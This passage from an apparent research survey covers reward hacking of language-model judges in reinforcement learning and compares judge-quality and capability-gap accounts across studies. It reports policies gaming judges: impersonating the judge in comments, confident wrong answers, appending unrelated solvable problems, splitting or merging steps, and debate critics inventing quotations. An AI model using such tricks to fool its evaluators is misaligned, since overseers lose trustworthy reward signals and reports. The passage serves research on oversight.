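| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column refers to general ability and allows for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. In Backdoor Code, more able models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect than the working ones from weaker models. The task therefore supports the gap account less than it first appears to, even though it looks like the strongest case for it.

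These games were between models whose training was already finished. No model trained against a particular Guard, so none could learn that Guard's weaknesses over thousands of attempts, which is how a policy learns to hack its judge.

### Larger policies under the same judge

The classic measurement from training favors the judge account. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then trained policies against the small reward models with PPO. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point. The gold judge's score followed

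R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where α measures the initial gain and β how quickly hacking eats into it. Setting the slope to zero shows that the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found that α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. To illustrate, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 the score peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 2.7. With β = 0.4 it peaks at 1.79, at a distance of 4.5. A modest improvement in the reward model allows much more training before the policy gets worse.

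They also replaced their usual 1.2B policy with a 6B one, making the policy five times larger relative to the reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy in both cases. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. These results held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

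Wang describes this result as contradicting other findings inside OpenAI, but the relevant footnote is about how much data a larger reward model needs. A better reason for caution is that Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the pattern might not hold for policies that could.

In a newer experiment, Raychev and colleagues, who found that larger judges trained better story-writing policies, also varied the size of the policy under a fixed 4B judge. With the thinking judge, larger policies' ratings peaked earlier, which fits the explanation that the size gap between policy and judge causes early peaks. But with the answer-only judge, the 4B policy peaked at step 420 and the 8B policy at step 450, both close to the end of training, and each larger policy ended with a higher rating.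 The size gaps were the same under both judges, so the gap alone cannot explain the early peaks. Even under the thinking judge, the 8B policy reached the highest peak of the four sizes. These results all depend on ratings from a gold judge, whose verdicts a second judge only weakly confirmed.

### Mistakes that are harder to spot

A better policy is likely to be harder to judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check answers from all 15. To compare the models' mistakes fairly, they used only problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts.

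Verifiers rejected wrong answers less often when a stronger model had written them. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Verifiers accepted most correct answers from every model, and slightly more from strong ones. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its Youden's index J would be 0.68 on Llama's answers and 0.17 on Qwen3's. By the 1/J² rule, training would then need about twice as many answers from Llama as it would with a perfect verifier, and about 35 times as many from Qwen3. The rule also assumes that the verifier's errors are random, which they are not.

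Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to see. Strong models often go wrong by missing a case early on and then reasoning correctly from there, so every later step looks sound. Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in those written by stronger models. Part of the drop may be due to faulty answer keys. A problem that all 15 models sometimes get wrong is more likely than most to have a faulty key, and a strong model's "wrong" answer to it may be right.

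A stronger verifier helped little where it was most needed, on answers from strong models and on hard problems. When strong models wrote the answers, neither GPT-4o nor Qwen2.5-7B improved answer selection much, so GPT-4o had little advantage. On hard mathematics problems, the average of verifiers' accuracy on correct answers and on wrong answers leveled off at around 65%, even for verifiers that were better at solving problems themselves. Verifiers often check an answer by comparing it with their own solution, which they get wrong on hard problems. Such mistakes appeared in 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer.

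The decline affected nearly every verifier, including some of the strongest models. This only partly fits the gap account, since better generators made checking harder even for capable verifiers. Zhou and colleagues also compared different finished models, whereas a policy that trains against one judge may change in ways other than becoming stronger.

Gupta and Joshi note that researchers had not directly measured the decline in reinforcement learning, but their survey includes a related case in which a weak judge scored medical answers against lists of criteria. As training went on, the policy earned credit for more criteria, and the share of this new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, judges that didn't use the lists preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, so part of the problem was the criteria themselves, which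 a better judge cannot fix.

### Crossing policies with judges

Wang designed an experiment to distinguish between the two accounts. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of held-out grade-school mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. Wang trained both policies with each of four judges: Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B, and a 3B Llama model. Wang also trained the smaller policy with an 8B Llama judge and two OLMo judges of 1B and 7B, and the larger policy with a 0.6B Qwen3 judge. Each of the 12 pairings had two to four runs.

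The judges received the problem and the solution but no answer key. They wrote no reasoning, and the reward came from the probabilities they gave to Yes and No when asked whether the final answer was correct. Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with eight problems per step and eight answers per problem, and no penalty for drifting from the original policy.

Wang measured a judge's quality before training by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The measure of hacking starts from the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. If f₀ is that share at the start and f the share later on, the fooled fraction is

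(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later has a fooled fraction of 50%.

Before the later stages of the experiment, Wang picked two pairs of cases for which the accounts make different predictions. The capability gap is the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds, so a higher number means the judge is further ahead. If the gap account is right, the judge with the larger gap in each pair should hold out at least as long as the other.

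| Pair | Policy and judge | Capability gap | Judge's AUC | Steps until 30% fooled | Steps until 50% fooled | Fooled in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B and 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17 | 26 | 81.6% |
| 1 | 1.5B and 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 45 | 90 | 41.4% |
| 2 | 0.5B and 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14 | 19 | 97.5% |
| 2 | 1.5B and 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 23 | 37 | 65.4% |

In both pairs, the judge with the bigger gap over its policy was fooled sooner and more completely, while the judge with the higher AUC took longer to fool. This contradicts the gap account, but there may be another explanation, because the bigger gap in both pairs involves the 0.5B policy. When Wang trained the policies with exact rewards, the 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points on held-out problems, whereas the 0.5B policy's gain of 2.2 points was too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.5B policy may therefore have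 had little to learn except how to fool the judge.

Comparing the two policies under the same judge gives a more direct test, since the judge doesn't change.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training, 0.5B policy | The same, 1.5B policy | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150, 0.5B policy | The same, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 55% | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 36% | 86% | 78% |
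| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 22% | 47% | 54% |
| Llama 3B | 45% | 54% | 91% | 91% |

Before training, all four judges accepted more wrong answers from the larger policy, in line with what Zhou and colleagues found. After training, the larger policy no longer had this advantage. Tripling the policy's size had no consistent effect on how easily it fooled the judge, while replacing the 1.5B judge with the 7B judge roughly halved the share of wrong answers accepted.

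Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between the judge's AUC and the fooled fraction late in training was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the capability gap and the fooled fraction was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Neither measure was clearly correlated with the speed of hacking.

These numbers favor the judge account but don't settle the question. Wang's capability gap is the judge's AUC in log-odds minus a constant for each policy. With only two policies, the gap and the AUC are nearly the same variable, and their correlations can differ only because of the contrast between those policies. The interval for the difference between −0.69 and −0.30 reaches zero. The 12 pairings also share judges and policies, so they carry less information than 12 independent experiments would, and Wang notes that this makes the intervals too narrow. Tests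 with two policy sizes also can't rule out a jump in hacking once a policy passes some threshold of ability.

The judge's quality depended on more than its size. Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool, but three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families ended with fooled fractions of 37% (Qwen), 67% (Llama) and 85% (OLMo). Accuracy before training doesn't fully measure quality either. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that judges with similar static accuracy diverged once a policy trained against them.

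No pairing of policy and judge in Wang's experiments raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points at any stage, and accuracy fell sharply under the weakest judges. The 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with the 1.5B Qwen judge and to 2% with the 1B OLMo judge. With the 7B judge, which is about 15 times the policy's size, accuracy ended where it began. The wrong answers that received high scores were ordinary incorrect solutions written in a confident tone. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this answer 0.82.

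Being larger than the policy therefore does not protect a judge that has to decide at a glance. Wang's experiment cannot show whether a judge weaker than the policy is worse still, because it has no clear example of one. The 0.6B judge has 0.39 times the parameters of the policy it trained, but it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems to the policy's 61%, so the two were about equally good at the task. The judge also came from a newer family of models. The policy fooled it about as quickly as it fooled the 1.5B judge, with the fooled fraction reaching 30% after 18 steps for the 0.6B judge and 17 for the 1.5B judge. The fooled fraction for the 1.5B judge reached 96.5%, which left almost no room for a weaker judge to do worse.

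### A judge that the policy overtakes

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a clear case of a policy overtaking its judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics and used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and less capable model, as a frozen judge. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each answer, and the reward was the share in the answer's favor. When asked to solve the validation problems itself, the judge got 66.7% right. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

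The policy kept improving after it became more accurate than its judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, about 6 points above the judge's own, while a policy trained with exact rewards peaked at 77.3%. Both policies started a little below 66.7%, so training with the weaker judge achieved more than half of the gain from exact rewards. A policy can thus learn from a judge to solve problems that the judge would get wrong, as one would expect if checking an answer is easier than producing it.

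After the peak, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into its answers. These comments appeared in about 90% of answers when training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. The policy also used an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and declared problems flawed. Eight verdicts per answer did not prevent this, because averaging does not remove a judge's bias.

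The policy's tricks also shortened the judge's visible assessments, from about 3,000 words to 500 over the course of training, and made them more superficial. The trainer can limit the length of a verdict, but a policy that gets the judge to check answers less carefully can leave much of the allotted compute unused.

To test a still weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off Flash Lite's hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge faster. Both accounts predict that result, because the policy stayed the same while the judge got worse. The experiments also include no judge that stayed stronger than the policy, so they show that hacking happens when the judge is weaker, but not that being weaker than the policy makes the hacking worse. Wang did vary the policy, but without a clearly weaker judge.

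### Adding a critic

If no stronger judge is available, a trainer can use the policy's own ability to help the weak judge. One method is debate, in which two players argue before the judge. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, Alice solves the problem, Bob reads her solution and writes a critique, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The same policy plays both parts under different prompts and learns from both. If six of eight verdicts favor Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25, so Bob can raise his reward by pointing out mistakes that the judge would have missed.

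| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% | falls |
| Weaker judge with debate | 74.7% | holds up |
| Exact rewards | 77.3% | levels off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the weaker judge alone and exact rewards. Kenton and colleagues consider the third column more important than the 2 points of extra accuracy. A developer whose task has no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so doesn't know when to stop training. A run that stays near its peak is therefore much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

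When the judge was limited to 50 words, a single critique was no longer enough to keep its verdicts reliable. Adding a third turn, in which Alice replies to Bob, made the verdicts considerably more stable and brought their accuracy close to what the normal judge reached with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, the extra turn did not help the normal judge.

The extra turns take a lot of compute, which we can estimate with the earlier formulas. Suppose that every turn, including its hidden reasoning, takes L tokens, and that the judge is a quarter of the policy's size N and reads L tokens once before giving eight verdicts. Suppose also that a normal verdict takes L tokens and a restricted one takes almost none. In each case, the trainer samples many versions of one turn, trains the policy on them, and has the policy write any further turns required before the judge can decide.

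With a critique, writing an answer and training Alice on it takes 8NL, and writing the critique that follows takes another 2NL. Writing a matching critique and training Bob on it takes 8NL more. The total is 18NL, compared with 8NL without a critique, and the judge has to decide twice. Adding a reply raises the policy's total to 12NL + 10NL + 8NL = 30NL.

| Setup | Policy | Judge | Total, in units of NL |
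|---|---|---|---|
| Normal judge alone | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Normal judge, critique | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Restricted judge alone | 8 | about 0.6 | about 9 |
| Restricted judge, critique and reply | 30 | about 1.7 | about 32 |

On these assumptions, a critique slightly more than doubles the compute per answer. Restricting the judge to short verdicts and adding a reply saves no compute, because the longer debate uses more of the larger model's compute than the short verdicts save. Debate makes sense when no better judge exists, but much less sense as a way to use a small judge when a larger one is available.

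The true increase may be much greater. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and debate took more steps to reach its peak. If progress is proportional to the learning rate, a run with a critique would need four times as many steps and about nine times the compute of a run with the judge alone. The comparison of peak accuracies does not control for this difference in compute. Training longer with the judge alone would not have helped, because the policy was already getting worse, but the same compute could have been used for a larger or more thorough judge.

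Debate can also fail because of the critic. In early runs with no length limit, the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer critiques until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but this also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. They think the players in a debate will probably hack the judge by default unless something restrains them. They also describe concurrent work by another group, whose policy could already solve most of its problems. In that work, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

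Even with the limit, Bob did not become an honest reviewer. Some of his critiques found steps that Alice had skipped, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Against the restricted judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Telling him in the prompt to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because he earned more reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. When the researchers instead used the answer key to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. Freezing the critic would have saved the compute used to train it, but preliminary runs with frozen critics only matched the judge alone or did worse.

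All of these problems have a final answer that is right or wrong, and a critic can point to the line where a calculation fails. Essays and advice have fewer such lines, and Kenton and colleagues expect a judge of such writing to find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. Their judge and policy also come from the same family of models. A person overseeing a far more capable system, or an old model overseeing a much newer one, might fail in ways that would not show up with this pairing.

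## Improving the evaluator as the policy improves

A judge that stays frozen while the policy improves may fall behind it. A trainer can spend extra compute on improving the judge instead of on every verdict, which improves all later rewards. Suppose 64 verdicts on an answer, taken together, are far more reliable than one. Collecting 64 for each of a million training answers takes 64 million verdicts. Collecting them for 10,000 answers takes 640,000, and the trainer can use the results as labels to teach the judge to reach the same conclusions in a single verdict. Weaver applied the same idea to choosing among finished answers by training a small scorer to reproduce the scores of 33 verifiers.

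Let n be the number of verdicts behind each label, D the number of labelled answers and T the number of answers in the training run. If we leave out the compute for teaching the judge, labelling saves compute when

nD + T < nT, or T > nD / (n − 1)

For large n, labelling saves compute overall once the policy writes slightly more answers than the trainer has labelled, but only if training makes one verdict from the judge as good as n verdicts were before.

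### Verifier, meta-verifier and proof generator

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed example, a system built at DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Answer keys are of little use for judging proofs, because many proofs have no final answer and faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct one.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it followed the required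 format.

This reward has a loophole: a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score gets full reward even if the flaws it lists are invented. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average grade of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate. However, the meta-verifier also assigned the grades in this comparison, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly.

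The proof generator is the policy. It writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (grade of the assessment)

A fundamentally flawed proof can earn a reward of 0.24 if the generator reports the flaws, but earns nothing if the generator rates it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The reward therefore favors finding and repairing flaws before submitting a proof. Without this training, the generator tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them.

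### Labels without mathematicians

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. At first, mathematicians labelled new proofs with the help of several verifier analyses of each. Shao and colleagues then automated the process:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
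3. If at least k valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a genuine flaw, the proof gets 1. The trainer discards any other proof or sends it to a mathematician.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

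The rule can catch flaws that a majority vote would miss. Suppose the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting a subtle gap in a proof. Most of 64 analyses will miss the gap, so a majority vote would accept the proof. But the chance that at least three analyses find it is 96%. The meta-verifier then only has to confirm a flaw that an analysis has pointed out, which is usually easier than finding one, as Christiano argued about holes in code. But if the verifier cannot detect a certain kind of gap, all 64 analyses will miss it, and the proof will enter the training data with a perfect score.

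The checks also use compute. For the example of 10,000 labelled proofs, the table assumes that half of the analyses report a flaw, that each of these gets eight checks, and that the verifier then trains by writing 16 new analyses of each labelled proof. Writing an analysis and learning from it takes about four times as much compute as a plain verdict, and the table counts each check as one verdict.

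| Use of compute | Equivalent number of verdicts |
|---|---|
| 64 analyses of each of 10,000 proofs | 640,000 |
| Checks of reported flaws | 2,560,000 |
| Training the verifier on the labels | 640,000 |
| One verdict on each of a million training answers | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 4,840,000 |

The total is about a thirteenth of the 64 million verdicts needed to analyze every training answer 64 times. More than half of it goes to checking reported flaws. Halving the number of checks per flaw would save 1.28 million verdicts, but halving the number of analyses would save 1.6 million, because fewer analyses also produce fewer reported flaws to check.

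At test time, Shao and colleagues did use many verdicts per answer, since a wrong proof of a contest problem is worth little. The final model wrote 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof, 4,096 in all. It then selected the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported flaws. From each pair it wrote an improved proof. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. If each of the 512 new proofs in a round also gets 64 analyses, a single hard problem can take more than half a million analyses.

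Mathematicians graded the resulting proofs. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results show that the whole system works, but not how much of its success came from improving the verifier and how much from the search.

Checking proofs remains difficult for language models. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of advanced proofs, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of invalid proofs when it also had to identify the error. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted over 95% of valid proofs but rejected only 32% of invalid ones. Requiring the right reason as well as the right verdict lowered the models' average success on invalid proofs by 12.3 points, which supports DeepSeek's decision to train on the reasons too.

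Labels can also come from outside the language models. *LeanPRM* (2026) had a model write each proof in both ordinary language and Lean, then used Lean's checker to label 152,000 steps in 10,634 proofs. Training on these labels raised a 4B verifier's accuracy at labelling steps from 48.2% to 74.7%, compared with 60.3% after training on a well-known set of human labels. The test proofs came from the same process as the training proofs, which favors the new labels, but the verifier also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. The Lean checker does not systematically miss the same errors as the verifier, although a formal proof may not exactly match its ordinary-language version.

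### Turning verdicts into training data

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's repeated verdicts can replace known answers when training a judge. They had a 32B model check eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, going through every solution step by step 16 times. The majority verdict on each step became its label. They then trained 14B judges to reproduce the checks that matched these labels.

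On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution, the best judge had an F1 score of 67.5. A judge trained on single checks scored 63.9, and one trained on checks by a model that had seen the correct answer scored 66.4. A checker that knows the answer may excuse a flawed step because the solution ends correctly. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps by hand, and their labels matched the majority labels on 89% of the steps and the single-check labels on 76%.

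They next used the judges to train a 7B policy with GRPO. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Judge's F1 score on ProcessBench | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 34.5% |
| Answer key | – | 43.9% |
| Judge that marks each step | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Judge that explains each mark | 65.7 | 47.4% |

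The judge that wrote explanations produced the better policy despite its lower static accuracy. That policy's lead over the one trained with the answer key also held when the researchers averaged 16 attempts per problem (about 45.2% against 41.4%), so it is not just luck in single attempts. An answer key rewards correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which a judge that checks the steps can reject. The result comes from only one policy model and one subject.

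One pass over the policy's 17,000 training problems, with 16 answers each, produces 272,000 answers. Checking each answer 16 times with the 32B model would have taken 4.4 million verdicts, compared with about a million from that model for labelling plus 272,000 from the smaller judge. The saving would grow with further passes.

The policy also found ways to exploit the judges:

- It attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The judge evaluated the appended problem and gave full marks, while real accuracy fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this.
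- When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the policy split simple arithmetic into many trivial steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 over the course of training.
- When the trainer divided step rewards by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of the policy's own 16 answers. This worked at first but collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. They conclude that repeated sampling is good for producing training data but unstable as a direct reward. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it counted votes among answers and did not test a reward based on 16 verdicts per answer. Their judge stayed frozen while the policy trained, and they suggest updating it as future work.

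### Training a solver and a checker together

If an answer key is available, reinforcement learning produces labelled examples for a judge as a by-product, since the trainer already knows which answers are correct. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, used these examples to train the policy itself as a judge. Their method, RL^V, adds a second objective to the usual one:

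total objective = reward for solving + λ × accuracy in answering "Is this solution correct?"

As in *Generative Verifiers*, the score is the probability of Yes. The model doesn't need to generate extra answers, but it has to process each answer again to learn from it. By the compute formulas, this adds at most 6NL to the usual 8NL per answer. Sareen and colleagues gave all methods the same training time, so their comparisons account for the extra compute.

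The trained judge helped most in choosing among finished answers. It matched the accuracy of an ordinary policy prompted to judge its own work, with 8 to 32 times less compute. With GRPO, however, raising λ increased the model's accuracy as a judge from about 50% to 80% but cut its accuracy as a solver from about 54% to 35%. With a related algorithm that does not divide by the spread of the rewards, solving was best at a λ of about 1, where judging was also good. All the rewards in these runs came from the answer key, so the runs don't show whether such a judge can train a policy.

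*RL Tango* (2025) trains a policy and a separate judge, both 7B models. The judge marks each step of a solution, and the policy's reward combines these marks with a check against the answer key. The judge's reward depends on whether its overall verdict matches the key. Training starts with 40 updates to the judge alone, then alternates between three updates to the policy and one to the judge.

With GRPO, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% to 46.1% after 200 policy updates. It matched plain GRPO's 200-update result in only 60 updates, which the paper calls a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. That figure leaves out the compute used by the judge. Per question, in units of NL, a plain GRPO update with five answers takes 5 × 8 = 40. If the judge's text is as long as the answer, the verdicts add 20, and an update of the judge takes about 82.

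| Training run | Policy updates | Judge updates | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 200 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Tango, same accuracy as GRPO | 60 | 60 | 8,520 |
| Tango, full run | 200 | 107 | about 20,800 |

On this estimate, Tango reaches GRPO's accuracy with about the same compute, not a third of it, and uses 2.6 times as much to score 9 points higher. The extra compute may still be worthwhile if GRPO would have leveled off.

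It is less clear that the judge has to keep improving during training. In a small experiment with a word puzzle, a policy with a frozen judge did worse than one trained without any judge. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that freezing the judge lowered results on all five of its benchmarks, and that the judge made more errors as the policy improved. But the frozen judges in both cases had little or no training in judging, so the experiments can't separate the effect of continued learning from the effect of having a good judge. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a judge first and then froze it. The policy learned to revise its answers using the judge's feedback, and even its first attempts improved. Comparing a well-trained frozen judge with one that keeps learning would answer the question.

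### When the policy grades itself

Without an answer key, training one model to both generate and judge answers is riskier than using a separate judge. A separate judge stays the same when the policy changes, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge prefers. If both roles share the same weights, an update can also raise the reward by making the judge more lenient.

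In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) observed this in a 7B model that learned to follow instructions by grading its own answers against checklists. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, a failure they call "always-yes collapse". They stabilized training with labelled examples of good and bad answers, recent answers labelled with the model's own most confident verdicts, and a penalty for approving answers that had failed overall. With these changes and eight verdicts per checklist item, the score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps.

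External judges giving one verdict per item did much better. After 200 steps, the policy reached 82.4% with gpt-oss-20b as the judge and 84.0% with gpt-oss-120b. With a frozen copy of the original policy as the judge, it did not improve. Using one model as both policy and judge saves the memory that a separate judge would occupy, but in this case a better judge was far more valuable.

Developers of large models may have no better judge than the model itself. For tasks that programs can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the policy as the judge, with lists of criteria and a small set of human annotations. Reinforcement learning improves the model in both roles. Because they share one model, the judge is as large as the policy, which in the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active per token. DeepSeek separated the roles more in DeepSeekMath-V2. In each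 round, it trained the verifier first and then started the generator from a copy of it, so the generator's updates could not make its judge more lenient.

### A code reviewer in use

OpenAI has trained a model to review code as well as write it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that can search the whole code base and run programs. By October 2025, it reviewed more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so both abilities should improve together.

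To find out how much compute a review needs, they varied the number of tokens the reviewer could use and measured how many known bugs it found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found many of the serious bugs. This is evidence from a working system that checking work can take much less compute than producing it. One well-chosen test may be enough to show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct change often requires a broad search.

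But as the token budget shrank, the reviewer's success fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people. A reviewer may therefore need a larger budget as models write more of the code. In everyday use, 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the model led the author to revise the code, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues think these rates are close enough to suggest that oversight is not weakening much. However, the rates cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they would look the same if it missed more and more bugs.

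The test set has a similar gap. It contains only bugs that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, so it leaves out whatever both had missed. The missed bugs are probably the hardest, so a small budget may look more adequate than it is. A reviewer that uses a large budget to find a new bug also can't get credit for it, because nobody has checked whether the finding is right.

OpenAI doesn't use the same reviewer to train the model that writes the code. During training, a missed bug is worse than a false alarm, so the reward model can be oversensitive, and it can use extra information about the task. A reviewer for programmers has to guess what the author intended, and people will ignore it if it raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want the following value to be as high as possible:

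P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only 10 minutes, the comment needs at least a 75% chance. In training, no person reads the comments, so they don't take up anyone's time.

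They also warn that a policy trained too hard to please a reviewer might write overly cautious or stylized code. A reviewer kept out of training can still catch tricks that work on the training reward, because the policy has not been trained against it. The reviewer may miss some of these tricks, since it may share weaknesses with the training reward.

### The evaluator's share as models grow

When the policy and the judge are the same size, the judge's compute per answer relative to the policy's is

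2N(L + V) / 8NL = (1 + V/L) / 4

The model size N cancels out, so the judge's share of total compute stays the same as both models grow. That share depends on how long the verdict is relative to the answer. The judge takes 22% of the total when its verdict is a tenth as long as the answer, 33% when they are the same length, and 56% when the verdict is four times as long. If larger policies make subtler mistakes that take longer to find, the share will rise.

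Improving the judge takes additional compute. In the example with 10,000 labelled proofs, labelling and training add the equivalent of 3.84 million verdicts. The table shows the judge's share of compute if verdicts are as long as answers.

| Design | Judge's share of compute |
|---|---|
| 64 verdicts on every answer | 97% |
| One verdict, improved judge, 1 million training answers | 71% |
| One verdict, improved judge, 10 million training answers | 41% |
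| One verdict, no improvement | 33% |

Improving the judge therefore takes substantial compute, though much less than 64 verdicts per answer. The compute per answer falls as the run gets longer, but only while the labels stay useful. If the policy makes new kinds of mistakes after every million answers, the trainer has to label new examples each time, and the share stays at about 71%.

### Shared blind spots

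A judge with the same weights as the policy may also make the same mistakes, so it will probably accept wrong answers that seemed right to the policy when it wrote them. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a 4B Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems without room to reason, judged its own answers, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

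Zhou then showed the answers to other judges. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen 4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

The new errors fooled every judge, so shared weights can't be the only cause. Zhou attributes the effect to the fact that all the judges score how plausible an answer looks. But acceptance rose by 20 to 25 points among the larger Qwen judges and by only 9 to 15 points among judges from other families. A common origin seems to make the problem worse, although Gemma's acceptance rate was already high and had less room to rise.

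The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 72% to 1% when it was asked to work out its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Telling the judge to recompute the answer, without making it commit to a result first, had not helped. When Zhou used the stricter procedure as the training reward, the policy did not learn to fool the judge.

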